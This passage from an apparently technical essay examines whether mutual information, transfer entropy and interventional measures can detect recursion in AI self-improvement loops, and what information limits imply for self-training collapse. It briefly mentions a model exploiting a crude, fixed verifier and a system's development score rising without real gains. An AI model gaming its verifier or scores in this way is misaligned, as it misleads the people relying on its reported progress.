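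Across all attempts, 6 of the 34 with the goal led to a working agent with less of the problem, as did 26 of the 206 without the goal. After adjusting for which parents could receive the goal, He estimates a difference of 3 percentage points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.36). Most of the apparent effect came from leaving out the failures.

### Trends within a run

So far we have assumed many runs, with one pair of gains from each, but researchers often have only one run or a few. Chen and colleagues found that, of the 90 studies that call their own loops recursive self-improvement, only 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the full loop outside the loop's own scoring. If researchers treat each pair of neighbouring rounds in a long run as a separate observation, dependence will appear wherever there is a trend.

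The null loop has such a trend, because acceptances become rarer as the incumbent's lucky score gets harder to beat. When we pool all pairs of neighbouring rounds from many null loops of 99 rounds each, a round accepts a proposal 11.7% of the time after an acceptance but only 3.4% of the time after a rejection. This difference arises only because a round that follows an acceptance is probably early in the loop, when acceptances are common. If we compare the same two rounds across runs, say rounds ten and eleven, the dependence disappears.

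Many real procedures also gain most at the start. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) measured language models that had up to ten attempts at each problem, with feedback between attempts. The second attempt accounted for 31% to 58% of the total gain, and the first five attempts for 71% to 87%. Pooling these attempts would show large gains next to other large gains. Feedback that a model wrote for itself changed final accuracy by −1.2 to +8.7 points compared with letting the model revise its answer without guidance, so much of the improvement over attempts didn't depend on feedback.

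An evaluator that becomes more lenient over time adds another trend, and so does an engineer who regularly installs newer models. We could subtract the trend if we knew its shape, but a loop that is getting better at improving itself also has a trend in its gains, and the subtraction might remove that too.

The test as written still doesn't work with a few runs instead of one, because an estimate of mutual information from a small sample is almost always above zero. If two gains are as independent as two fair coin flips and we have ten runs, the standard estimate, which puts the observed frequencies into the formula, averages about 0.09 bits. To make the test usable, we would have to check whether the estimate is higher than chance would produce.

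### Recursion without any dependence

These problems all concern loops that pass the test but shouldn't. A fully recursive loop can also fail the test.

Loop C, which works out each new factor from its own results, is such a loop. It has a fixed start and no randomness, so every run gains 0.1 in round one and 0.171 in round two. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a quantity is, and it is zero for both gains because we know their values in advance. Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. It can never exceed the entropy of either quantity, so it is also zero for these two gains.

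Varying the starting conditions can make the mutual information between gains positive. If a coin toss sets loop C's first factor to either 0.9 or 0.8, we can predict the second gain exactly from the first, and they have 1 bit of mutual information. The same coin toss also gives 1 bit for loop A, which never changes its factor, and a coin toss between two timetables gives 1 bit for loop B. The value depends on how much the experimenter varies the starting conditions, and it is the same for all three loops.

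Language models normally generate text partly at random, so real loops are rarely this predictable. But fixing the random seeds to make an experiment reproducible brings the mutual information closer to zero without making the loop any less recursive.

### When two influences cancel

A random loop can hide its recursion too. Let $X$ be the gain in round one and $Y$ the gain in round two, each measured relative to its average over many runs, so that a negative value means a below-average gain. Let $U$ be how easy the starting system was to improve, and let $E$ be the luck of the first edit. $U$ and $E$ are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The gains are

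$$X = U + E \qquad\qquad Y = X - 2U$$

An easy start makes the first gain larger but uses up the easy fixes before round two, which is why the −2U term is there. The loop is recursive because a larger first gain also improves the improver, which adds the same amount to the second gain.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Y = E - U$. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$, which measures whether they tend to rise and fall together, is the variance of $E$ minus the variance of $U$, or 1 − 1 = 0. Because $X$ and $Y$ are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent, so their mutual information is zero.

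Yet if somebody raises $X$ by one without changing $U$, $Y$ also rises by one. This effect doesn't show up in the log because runs with large first gains mostly had easy starts. Among runs with $X = 2$, the average $U$ is 1, so the average second gain is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. Among runs with $X = 0$, the average $U$ is 0, so the average second gain is also 0.

Such an exact balance is unlikely, since any number other than 2 in the second equation would create some dependence. But if the number is close to 2, the dependence is hard to detect. With 1.9, the mutual information is about 0.002 bits, and it would take roughly 2,800 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% level. With 3, the gains have a clear negative correlation of about −0.32. The loop would then pass the test, but anybody looking at the data would conclude that large first gains hurt round two, when in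 fact they help.

A similar balance is quite plausible in a self-improvement loop. The improver tends to solve easy problems first, so the remaining ones are harder just as it may be getting better.

### When the effect depends on something else

Dependence can also disappear because the same change helps in some circumstances and harms in others. Suppose round one stores its notes in format $X$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In round two, the improver uses reader $Z$, which a fair coin sets to 0 or 1, and each reader can open only the format with its own number. Let $Y = 1$ if round two fails and $Y = 0$ if it succeeds. Round two fails exactly when $X$ and $Z$ differ, so $Y$ is the exclusive-or of $X$ and $Z$.

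Round two fails half the time whichever format round one uses, so the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is zero. But in any particular run, with the reader already chosen, changing the format would change the outcome.

An experiment on the format alone would not detect this either. Round two fails half the time whether we set the format to 0 or 1 in every run, so the format on its own has no influence on the outcome under the definition of causal influence that compares probabilities. We can detect the influence only if we hold the reader fixed or at least record it. Among runs with reader 0, the format and the outcome have 1 bit of mutual information. LuValle and colleagues describe the same situation for a signal mixed with random noise. The signal and the output have no mutual information, although flipping the signal while keeping the same noise always changes the output.

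This balance is fragile too. If the improver uses reader 0 in 60% of runs and reader 1 in 40%, the mutual information rises from zero to about 0.03 bits. That is still very little for a factor that determines whether each round succeeds.

### When does dependence track causation?

Hans Reichenbach's principle of the common cause, published in 1956, is a standard statement of the link between dependence and causation. If two quantities are dependent, then one causes the other, or some third thing causes both. *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models* (2016) separates this from the further, quantitative claim that if the dependence comes only from common causes and we hold all of them fixed, the two quantities become independent, as the gains did once we knew the base model.

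*Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) notes that Reichenbach assumed no effect precedes its cause. Under that assumption, round two of a loop can't have caused round one, which leaves an influence of round one on round two, a common cause, or both as explanations for their dependence. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) adds selection as another explanation. Reichenbach's principle in its usual form holds only if nobody has filtered the data in a way that depends on both quantities, which writers often leave unstated.

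To infer causes from data, researchers usually rely on two conditions, which *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* (2012) sets out. The causal Markov condition generalises Reichenbach's idea. Once we know a quantity's direct causes, only its effects can tell us anything more about it. The causal faithfulness condition requires quantities to be dependent unless the causal Markov condition implies that they are independent, which rules out causal influences that cancel out by accident.

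A third assumption, causal sufficiency, is that the data include all common causes. According to *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (2023), if faithfulness and sufficiency both hold, we can use independence tests to narrow the causal structure down to a set of alternatives that all produce the same independencies.

Assuming faithfulness, statistical dependence between rounds is necessary for round one to affect round two. Dependence is sufficient for some causal influence between them if the rounds have no hidden common causes and nobody has selected the data. Nearly all of these assumptions are doubtful in self-improvement loops.

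Causal sufficiency seems the hardest to satisfy. Rounds of the same run share a model, tasks and an evaluator, and a log of scores doesn't record how well these suit each other. The assumption about selection is also doubtful, because a loop works by keeping some versions and discarding others, so an archive of surviving agents is a filtered sample. Recording every proposal, including failures, helps a lot, but few people would think to include attempts that crashed before producing a score.

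The causal Markov condition is less of a worry, provided that our variables include everything that one round leaves for later ones. It doesn't require Wang's simplification that only the current program matters. Organon violates that simplification, because its agent can consult results from much earlier in the run. We can still apply the causal Markov condition to Organon if we include the stored history as a variable, but not if we have only a list of gains.

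We have already seen loops break faithfulness through exact predictability, opposing effects and an exclusive-or. A loop that reacts to its own results can also produce cancellations systematically. Suppose an agent responds to a poor round by making more attempts in the next, just enough to bring the gain back to normal. The second gain would then look unrelated to the first, even though the first determined how many attempts the agent made. Similarly, a good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees however cold it is outside, so a record of indoor and outdoor temperatures shows no relation between them.

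Faithfulness also fails if the rest of the system completely determines the improver, a case that Chen and colleagues analyse. Suppose a coin toss sets the first factor in loop C. After round one, the next factor is always the square of the current error. Once we know the error, we also know the factor, so observing the factor can't improve our prediction of round two, even though round two uses it directly. This is one reason we can learn so little about improvers from ordinary run logs.

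An experimenter can fix some of these problems by tossing a coin to choose which edit round one keeps, so that no common cause can affect the choice, and by counting every run, which removes the selection. Randomising would also expose the hidden influence in the example with $U$ and $E$, because the first gain would no longer reflect how easy the start was. It wouldn't reveal the exclusive-or unless the log also recorded the reader. Loop A would still pass, since its first round affects how much the second can gain.

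## Can a directed or interventional information measure detect recursion?

Mutual information is the same in both directions, and it doesn't account for what happened earlier in the run. Researchers who study other coupled systems, such as the heart and lungs, have the same problem and have developed directed measures. To apply these to a self-improvement loop, let $X_t$ be the edit the loop makes to its improver just before round $t$, and let $Y_t$ be the gain in round $t$.

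### Transfer entropy and directed information

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy. In its simplest form, it is the mutual information between the edit and the next gain when we already know the previous gain:

$$T_{X \to Y} = I(X_t; Y_t \mid Y_{t-1}) = \sum p(y_t, y_{t-1}, x_t)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{t-1}, x_t)}{p(y_t \mid y_{t-1})}$$

The fraction compares the prediction of the gain from the previous gain and the edit with the prediction from the previous gain alone. If knowing the edit never changes the prediction, every fraction is 1 and the transfer entropy is 0 bits. We can also include more of the earlier gains and edits in the predictions.

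Swapping $X$ and $Y$ now changes the result, and whatever the earlier gains predict no longer counts as an influence of the edit. Schreiber tested this on a simulated chain in which each link affects only the next. Transfer entropy backward along the chain was consistent with zero at every coupling strength, while the mutual information between a link and its neighbor's later state was often positive in both directions. In recordings from a sleeping patient, he found more transfer from heart rate to breathing than the reverse, but he warned that both could be responding to an outside trigger.

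If we know about such a trigger and have recorded it, we can condition on it too. A hidden one is harder to handle. In the earlier example, a coin gives each run a strong or a weak base model, so that each round has a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of a large gain. Suppose the loop also edits its improver before each round with that same probability, and the edits have no effect. The edit and the next gain still have 0.32 bits of mutual information. Conditioning on one previous gain reduces this to 0.09 bits, and conditioning on two reduces it to 0.06, because each gain is further evidence of which model the run has. A long enough history would remove the false transfer entirely, but it might not if the hidden cause changed during the run, as when an engineer makes repairs that nobody logs.

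James Massey introduced directed information in 1990. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give it as a sum over all rounds:

$$I(X_{1:n} \to Y_{1:n}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(X_{1:t};\, Y_t \mid Y_{1:t-1})$$

Here $X_{1:t}$ means all the edits up to round $t$. The formula assumes that each edit comes before the gain with the same number. Dubnov (2026), in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, says researchers must settle this timing before they estimate anything. If a log numbers each edit by the round that produced it, the edit comes after the gain with the same number, which violates the assumption.

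Abel and colleagues also restate a conservation law, which splits the total mutual information between edits and gains into a part from edits to gains and a part from gains to edits. Suppose that a fair coin toss decides whether each round's gain is large or small, that the loop edits its improver only after a large gain, and that the edits have no effect. Over two rounds, edits and gains have 1 bit of mutual information. All of it runs from gains to edits, so the directed information from edits to gains is zero. If we used only ordinary mutual information, we could mistake the fact that edits follow large gains for evidence that edits cause them.

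Directed information is never more than the mutual information, so it is zero for loop C, whose gains we can predict in advance. It also has the same problem with hidden common causes as transfer entropy.

### Prediction and causal effect

Conditioning on earlier gains can also hide a real influence. Suppose the first gain is large or small with equal probability, the loop edits its improver exactly when that gain is large, and the second gain is large exactly when the loop made the edit. This loop is recursive because a large first gain changes the improver, and the changed improver produces a large second gain. But once we know the first gain, we also know the second, so knowing about the edit can't improve the prediction, and the transfer entropy from the edit to the second gain is 0 bits.

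In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) give a counterexample with this structure. They argue that the correct answer is 1 bit and note that directed information fails in the same way.

Transfer entropy rises as the edits follow the gains less closely. If the loop does the opposite of its rule one time in ten, the transfer entropy rises from 0 to 0.47 bits. If the loop ignores the first gain and edits on a coin toss, the transfer entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible. This is nearly the reverse of what a test of recursion should show, since the loop with the highest value is the one whose edits don't depend on its own results.

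Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, found the same effect in a larger system. They distinguish how much knowing a source helps us predict a target from how much changing the source would alter the target. They tested a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. All the cells update together, and the same rule sets each cell's next state from its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule they chose, much of the row settles into a background pattern that repeats every four steps. A cell's own past predicts its future almost perfectly there, so almost no transfer entropy comes from its neighbour. But a two-state cell couldn't produce a four-step cycle on its own, and changing the neighbour would change the cell's next state. Over the whole row, transfer entropy from one neighbour averaged 0.08 bits,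 while a measure based on interventions gave 0.52.

Transfer entropy from cells two places away was also positive, although influence can travel only one place per step. Those cells were correlated with the neighbour that did have an effect.

Lizier and Prokopenko describe conditions under which transfer entropy is a reasonable substitute for an experiment. It must be conditioned on every other direct cause of the target, and on only as much of the target's past as directly affects it. Under these conditions, transfer entropy averaged 0.521 bits in their automaton, against 0.523 for the intervention-based measure. They knew all the causes because they had chosen the automaton's rule. In a self-improvement loop, the causes would include the solver's state, the tasks and the evaluator. The log would also have to contain the combinations that matter, such as a good improver with a poor solver,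 which a loop that improves both together may never produce.

Even a correct positive result can be hard to interpret. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) gives an example that we can translate into a loop. After an edit, the next gain switches from small to large or from large to small. Without an edit, it repeats the last gain. If the loop edits at random, the transfer entropy from edit to gain is 1 bit. But neither the edit nor the previous gain helps predict the next gain on its own, so the bit comes from the two together and it would be wrong to attribute it to the edit alone. James and colleagues explain that conditioning on a quantity doesn't subtract its influence, because conditioning can remove information that two sources share but can also add information that only their combination provides.

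A more basic limit is that no measure calculated only from a log can distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same log. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, imagine two components that start in opposite states, 0 and 1. In one version, each component copies the other's last state at every step. In the other, each reverses its own last state and ignores the other component. Both components alternate between 0 and 1 in either version, so the logs are identical and transfer entropy is zero for both. The same limit applies to loops B and C, which produce the same log although one follows a timetable and the other works from its own results.

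### Setting the edit from outside

Ay and Polani compare their solution to adding dye to a river. If a dye that isn't normally in the water turns up downstream, the water must have carried it there. The equivalent for information is to set one quantity at random, independently of everything else in the system, and see whether another quantity then depends on it. They replace the ordinary conditional probabilities in mutual information with interventional ones:

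$$I(X \to Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,P(y \mid do(x))\,\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,P(y \mid do(x'))}$$

They call this "information flow" and take $p(x)$ from the undisturbed system. A loop that always makes the same edit therefore has no information flow from that edit, even if a different edit would have changed everything after it. It is better for the experimenter to choose $p(x)$ so that every possible edit has a nonzero probability. We can call the resulting measure interventional information.

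**Result.** Suppose an experimenter sets $X$ at random, independently of everything else, and gives every value a positive probability. Then $X$ and $Y$ have positive mutual information exactly when the distribution of $Y$ under $do(X = x)$ depends on $x$.

**Proof.** $X$ is assigned at random, so $Y$ has the same distribution in the runs where $X = x$ as it would if somebody set $X$ to $x$, which means $P(y \mid X = x) = P(y \mid do(X = x))$. If this distribution is the same for every $x$, then $X$ and $Y$ are independent and their mutual information is zero. If it differs between two values of $x$, then $X$ and $Y$ are dependent, because both values occur with positive probability, and their mutual information is positive.

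The proof requires every value to be possible because a value that the experimenter never sets might be the only one with a different effect. A similar proposition in Ay and Polani requires this only of the variables that the experimenter holds fixed, but the loop that always makes the same edit shows that the requirement must also hold for $X$.

Setting $X$ at random solves the case of hidden cancellation. There the second gain was $Y = X - 2U$, where $U$ was how easy the starting system was to improve, and ordinary runs gave zero mutual information. Suppose the experimenter instead draws $X$ from a bell curve with the same spread as before, regardless of $U$. A third of the variance of $Y$ then comes from $X$, and the two have 0.29 bits of mutual information. (The result extends to continuous quantities like these, with densities in place of probabilities.)

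Interventional information doesn't solve the exclusive-or case, where round two fails whenever the stored format and the reader have different numbers. Setting the format alone doesn't change the chance of failure, so the interventional information is zero unless we also hold the reader fixed. Ay and Polani have a version of their measure that sets other variables too, and it gives 1 bit from format to outcome. It also gives 1 bit from reader to outcome when we hold the format fixed, although the outcome contains only 1 bit in total. The format and the reader therefore each have an influence, but we can't add the two values up as shares of the outcome. James and colleagues conjectured that this measure would mix up individual and joint influences, and in this case it does.

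Janzing and colleagues measure "causal strength" differently. They draw the system as a diagram with an arrow for each direct influence, corrupt one arrow, and measure how much the distribution of the whole system changes. They require an arrow's strength to be at least the conditional mutual information between its two ends, given the target's other direct causes. For the exclusive-or, this minimum is 1 bit, so the measure detects the format's influence without holding the reader fixed.

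Janzing and colleagues assume that no variable outside the diagram influences more than one of the variables in it. They also require causal strength to equal ordinary mutual information when $X$ is the only cause of $Y$ and the two have no common cause. Causal strength is therefore zero for a loop that always makes the same edit. They chose this deliberately, because they want to measure the influence $X$ has in practice, not the influence it could have. A test for recursion usually needs to measure the influence $X$ could have, because it depends on what the loop would have done if an earlier round had gone differently.

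### Why a positive result is not enough

Suppose an edit raises the chance of a large later gain from 0.1 to 0.9. If a fair coin flip determines whether a run gets the edit, the interventional information is 0.53 bits. An edit that lowers the chance from 0.9 to 0.1 also gives 0.53 bits, because the formula depends only on how different the two distributions are. So by this measure, a loop that was making its own improver worse could look as recursive as one that was improving it.

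The average causal effect is a simpler quantity that does have a sign. It is the probability of a large gain when we make the edit minus the probability when we don't, so the two edits have effects of +0.8 and −0.8. It is less sensitive in other ways, though. For the exclusive-or, it is zero unless we hold the reader fixed. With numerical gains, it compares only the averages, so it misses an edit that makes gains more variable without changing their mean. We can calculate both quantities from the same experimental data, but we need the average causal effect to claim improvement.

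It is also hard to know which part of the loop carried the influence. In the three small loops, the answer depends heavily on what we set and what we measure. In the table, a fair coin chooses between two values each time. The error after round one is either left at 0.9 or reset to 1 before the loop picks its next factor, and the factor for round two is either 0.9 or 0.8.

| | Loop A (fixed factor) | Loop B (timetable) | Loop C (own results) |
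|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy from factor to gain, undisturbed log | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Set the error, measure the next gain | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Set the factor, measure the next gain | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Set the error, measure the next factor | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Setting the error changes the next gain even in loop A, because it changes how much error is left to remove. Setting the factor also changes the next gain in every loop, but this shows only that a better improver produces larger gains. It can't show that the loop's own work made the improver better, because the experimenter sets the factor by coin flip, overriding whatever normally determines it. Only the last row distinguishes loop C from the others, and it requires identifying the improver and observing it directly.

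Real edits often affect both the solver and the improver, as the bug fixer's search tool may. If we flip a coin to decide whether the whole agent gets the tool, a positive result could come entirely from the tool's effect on the solver. To isolate the improver's effect, we would have to vary the improver while holding the solver fixed, which is the idea behind the swap test. In Ay and Polani's terms, this means setting the solver as well as the edit.

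The result also depends on how soon after the edit we measure. Dubnov simulated a four-limbed walker whose limbs could either sense only their own force or receive messages about the force of the others. When one limb and the central control both failed, messages from other limbs improved predictions of a limb's next action by 2.28 bits, compared with 0.20 bits for a limb's own sensor. This estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2.32 bits across training seeds. The walker with messages also stayed closer to its route, with an average error of 1.61 instead of 2.40. But the messages showed no stable advantage in predicting the walker's later error. Dubnov concludes that later events can hide information that was useful for an earlier action. An edit to an improver could similarly have a clear effect on the next proposal and a barely detectable one on a benchmark score several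 rounds later.

### Estimating the bits

All these values assume that we know the probabilities, but in practice we have to estimate them from runs, and the usual estimate is too high on average when the quantities are independent. With $r$ possible values of one, $s$ of the other and $N$ runs, the excess is approximately

$$\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2N \ln 2}$$

For ten values on each side and 100 runs, this is 81/138.6, or about 0.58 bits. The approximation is rough here because the 100 runs are spread over 100 combinations. An exact calculation gives 0.69 bits if all the combinations are equally likely. Both figures exceed the 0.53 bits from an edit that really raises the chance of a large gain from 0.1 to 0.9.

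Transfer entropy needs even more data. If we condition on a previous gain with ten possible values, we have to estimate ten separate tables, and we need about 1,000 runs to bring the approximate bias back to 0.58 bits. Schreiber used ten runs of 100,000 steps each for one of his simulations, far more than anybody is likely to get from a loop that runs a coding agent on a set of tasks every round.

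Researchers can subtract an estimate of the bias, and they usually also run a permutation test. They shuffle the source values many times, recalculate the transfer entropy each time, and report an influence if the original transfer entropy is higher than about 95% of the shuffled results. If there is no real influence, the test should give a false positive about 5% of the time.

The permutation test works only if shuffling removes nothing except the influence. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) defines transfer entropy for stationary processes, whose probabilities don't change over time, but a system that is learning isn't stationary. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) trained agents on two games and tested pairs of agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced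 each other. The permutation test still detected an influence in 100.00% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in the other.

The agents often chose actions at random at first, then gradually did so less. Each agent's actions therefore had a trend, and shuffling destroyed it, which made the original data look far more dependent than the shuffled versions. Papadopoulos and Psannis found the same failure in artificial sequences of zeros and ones that involved no learning, and it disappeared when they removed the trend.

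Leaving out the early part of training reduced false positives to 3.05% in one game, but only to 11.8% in the other. Dividing each run into blocks of time and shuffling only within blocks worked better, with false-positive rates of 5.25% and 5.50%. This version detected 82.5% of the real links of moderate strength planted in the first game, but with four learners in that game, false positives rose to 9.80%. It can also miss an influence that builds up slowly, because shuffling within short blocks leaves a slow trend intact.

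That last weakness matters a lot for self-improvement loops, because an improver that gradually gets better would produce this kind of slow trend. Shuffling within blocks also needs many rounds per block. Papadopoulos and Psannis had thousands of rounds in each run, but a self-improvement loop may have fewer than a hundred.

Randomising the edit helps with the statistics as well as the causal question. If a coin decides which runs get the edit and the edit has no effect, the results would have been the same under any assignment, and every assignment was equally likely. We can therefore shuffle the assignments between runs without worrying about trends within each run. Having few possible outcomes also keeps the bias small. With two possible edits, two possible gains and 100 runs, it is about 0.007 bits.

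## Do information limits decide whether a loop can keep improving?

We can also use information theory to work out how much a loop could ever learn, without measuring how one round influences the next. A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what a system can learn from its own outputs, and some people take it to mean that self-improvement must stall or go backwards. Others have proposed conditions on information under which self-improvement would continue.

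### What a closed loop cannot gain

Let $W$ be some fact about the outside world that the system is unsure of, and let $S_t$ be the system after round $t$. Call the loop closed if it produces $S_{t+1}$ from $S_t$ alone, perhaps with random numbers that have nothing to do with $W$. Anybody who knows $S_t$ then learns nothing more about $W$ from $S_{t+1}$, so $I(W;S_{t+1} \mid S_t) = 0$. We can split the information that the two versions jointly have about $W$ in two ways:

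$$I(W;S_t) + I(W;S_{t+1} \mid S_t) = I(W;S_{t+1}) + I(W;S_t \mid S_{t+1})$$

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative. This gives the data-processing inequality:

$$I(W;S_{t+1}) \le I(W;S_t)$$

Suppose $W$ is a coin toss and the system's record of it is right nine times in ten, so the record contains 0.53 bits of information about $W$. If the next round copies the record with the same error rate, the copy is right 82% of the time and contains 0.32 bits. A perfect copy would keep all 0.53 bits, but no way of processing the record could produce more information about $W$.

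Most self-improvement loops aren't closed. The bug fixer, for example, writes its own proposals, but its test results depend on real bugs. If it keeps only the decision to accept or reject, each proposal adds at most 1 bit about the outside world. However long it runs on the same 100 bugs, it can't learn more from them than the information in those bugs and their tests.

### Refitting a model to its own samples

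A closed loop can't gain information, and one that learns from random samples of its own output usually loses some. The standard example starts with a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Draw 60 samples, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 60 samples from that, and continue. The maximum-likelihood fit takes the samples' mean and their average squared distance from that mean. This distance comes out slightly too small on average, because the samples' own mean fits them better than the true mean does. With $n$ samples,

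$$E[\sigma^2_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) E[\sigma^2_t]$$

After 40 generations the expected variance is $(59/60)^{40}$, or about 51% of the original. A few runs with high variance pull this average up, and the median run retains only about 26%. The centre of the distribution also drifts, and its expected squared distance from the starting point is 0.49, exactly the amount by which the expected variance has fallen.

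Dividing by 59 instead of 60 removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at 1. The median variance still falls to about half after 40 generations because random rises and falls multiply. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance.

Adding a little real data to each generation stops the collapse. If 6 of the 60 samples in every generation come from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 92% of its original value. Drawing more samples each time also stops the collapse, even without real data. With 60 samples in the first generation, 240 in the second and $60t^2$ in generation $t$, the expected variance never falls below 97% of its original value. This second loop is still closed and gains no new information, but it loses much less than a loop that draws 60 samples every time.

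### When does self-training collapse?

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, extends this argument to language models. Each generation trains on a mixture of the true data distribution $P$ and the current model's own distribution $Q_t$:

$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1 - \alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

The next model is whichever fits this mixture best, as in ordinary language-model training. A share $\alpha_t$ of the mixture is "exogenous" signal, whose correctness doesn't depend on what the model currently produces. This signal can include fresh data, simulator results, or outputs that an external verifier has approved.

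The first collapse result assumes that $\alpha_t$ is zero, that every generation draws the same finite number of samples, and that the model is flexible enough to overfit them. The entropy of the model's outputs then falls on average, so the outputs become less varied. The second result assumes that $\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero while each generation adds random error of a constant size. The model's mean then drifts away from the true mean. Several models that train on one another's outputs also form a closed loop, so using an ensemble only delays collapse.

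Collapse depends on the fixed sample size more than Zenil's summary suggests. The refitting loop with a growing number of samples has $\alpha_t = 0$ at every step, yet it never collapses. A vanishing external signal therefore rules out lasting gains in information, but it leads to collapse only if the sampling errors also keep accumulating.

Zenil states that the results don't show that every form of recursive self-improvement collapses. If $\alpha_t$ always stays above some positive level, and the model can fit any mixture exactly, $Q_t$ converges to $P$. With $\alpha_t$ fixed at 0.1, 1.5% of the starting error remains after 40 generations. But a loop that only imitates $P$ can't improve further once it matches $P$.

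The paper argues more broadly that $\alpha_t$ must go to zero because predictions of an intelligence explosion assume increasingly autonomous systems. This doesn't follow if autonomy means working without people. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a system called A-Evolve-Training that ran the whole post-training process of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds without human involvement. It detected that its development score was rising without a matching gain in external performance, and changed its search in response. It could do this only because it still had an outside measurement.

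Zenil replies that language and open-ended reasoning have no perfect verifier, that a learned verifier can itself collapse, and that a model will exploit a crude, fixed verifier. These are serious practical problems, but a verifier doesn't need to be perfect to be useful, and one that is right nine times in ten still gives the system a lot of information.

### What computation can add

A system can also improve without gaining any Shannon information. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so once we know the number, the factors have an entropy of zero. Finding them still takes work, and the answer can be useful. The data-processing inequality doesn't measure this work, because in Shannon's terms a system already has all the information in anything that follows from what it stores.

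The rules of chess or Go determine the best move in every position, so a program that stores the rules has all the Shannon information about perfect play before its first game. It may still play terribly. By playing itself, it converts some of what the rules imply into moves it can find in the time it has. Similarly, axioms imply every theorem a prover can derive from them, but a prover that saves its lemmas can reach later theorems sooner.

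Zenil treats systems like AlphaZero, which learned by self-play, as externally anchored, because the rules of the game don't depend on the program's current style of play. This sense of "external" differs from the one in the data-processing inequality. A program that checks its guesses at a number's factors by multiplying them has a reliable signal that counts towards $\alpha_t$, even if the check runs on the same computer and adds no outside facts. So a loop can be closed in the Shannon sense and still avoid Zenil's collapse conditions.

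Zenil also suggests searching for the shortest programs that could have produced the data. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, the search might find "print the even numbers" and predict 10. Zenil says this escapes the data-processing inequality because the preference for short programs adds information. But that preference is the same whatever produced the numbers, so it can't add information about their source. The inequality still applies, though the search may make much better use of the four numbers than a table of frequencies would.

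According to Chen, Wang and Qu, a position paper by Schaul makes the more general proposal that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if its feedback is informative and matches the goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. A game's rules can provide such feedback, but the system can't use them to learn the result of a coin toss it never observed.

### A threshold for unbounded growth

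*When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data* (Ando, 2025) proposes a condition under which a loop grows forever. An agent has a stored context of size $\|C_t\|$. Each round, it combines the context with random noise to produce a message $m_t$, or "meaning", and adds the message to the context. A function $\Omega$ measures how much information the message contributes, for example as the number of bits that compression removes from the message.

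The theorem has two main assumptions. First, there is a threshold $\Gamma$ such that whenever the context is larger than $\Gamma$, the next message contributes more than $\Gamma$. Second, the context grows by at least a fixed fraction $\delta$ of that contribution. Once the context has passed the threshold, every round adds at least $\delta\Gamma$, so after $k$ further rounds

$$\|C_{t+k}\| \ge \|C_t\| + k\,\delta\,\Gamma$$

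The proof correctly shows that this quantity grows without limit once the context crosses the threshold. But the assumptions already contain most of that conclusion, since any quantity that always grows by at least a fixed amount has no upper limit.

Ando tries to justify the first assumption with a lemma that compression shortens every non-empty string by at least one bit. No lossless method can do this, because there are 1,024 strings of ten bits and only 1,023 shorter strings, so they can't all be shortened to different strings. Another theorem, that a context starting below the threshold stays below it, also fails. With $\Gamma = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a context of size 95 and a message that contributes 80 satisfy the theorem's limit on growth, but the next context can have size 103.

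More importantly, a system can grow without getting better at anything. A program that adds a page of the letter "a" and a random serial number to a file every round can satisfy the growth theorem's assumptions. Ando illustrated the theorem by feeding a small language model its own output ten times. With random sampling, the text grew by about 22 tokens (word fragments) per round, to 218, but it stopped at 9 tokens without randomness. The experiment measured text length, not the model's performance. Ando also shows that a fixed limit on context size, which real models have, prevents the unbounded growth.

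### Tasks that still have something to teach

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) proposes information conditions for a loop and tests the loop on task performance. The loop starts with three copies of one language model. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia article $d$ and writes a task $q$. The Judge, which never changes, uses the article to write a grading rubric $\mathcal{G}$. The Solver sees only the task and has to search for the information it needs. Training improves both the Challenger and the Solver, and rewards the Challenger most for tasks on which the Solver scores about half marks.

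They give two conditions for the loop to provide something learnable:

$$I(q;d) > 0 \qquad\qquad I(\mathcal{G};d \mid q) > 0$$

The first requires the task to depend on the article, which rules out a Challenger that writes the same generic questions whatever it has read. The second requires the rubric to contain information from the article that the task doesn't reveal. If any answer on the right topic would satisfy the rubric, the Solver gains little by searching well.

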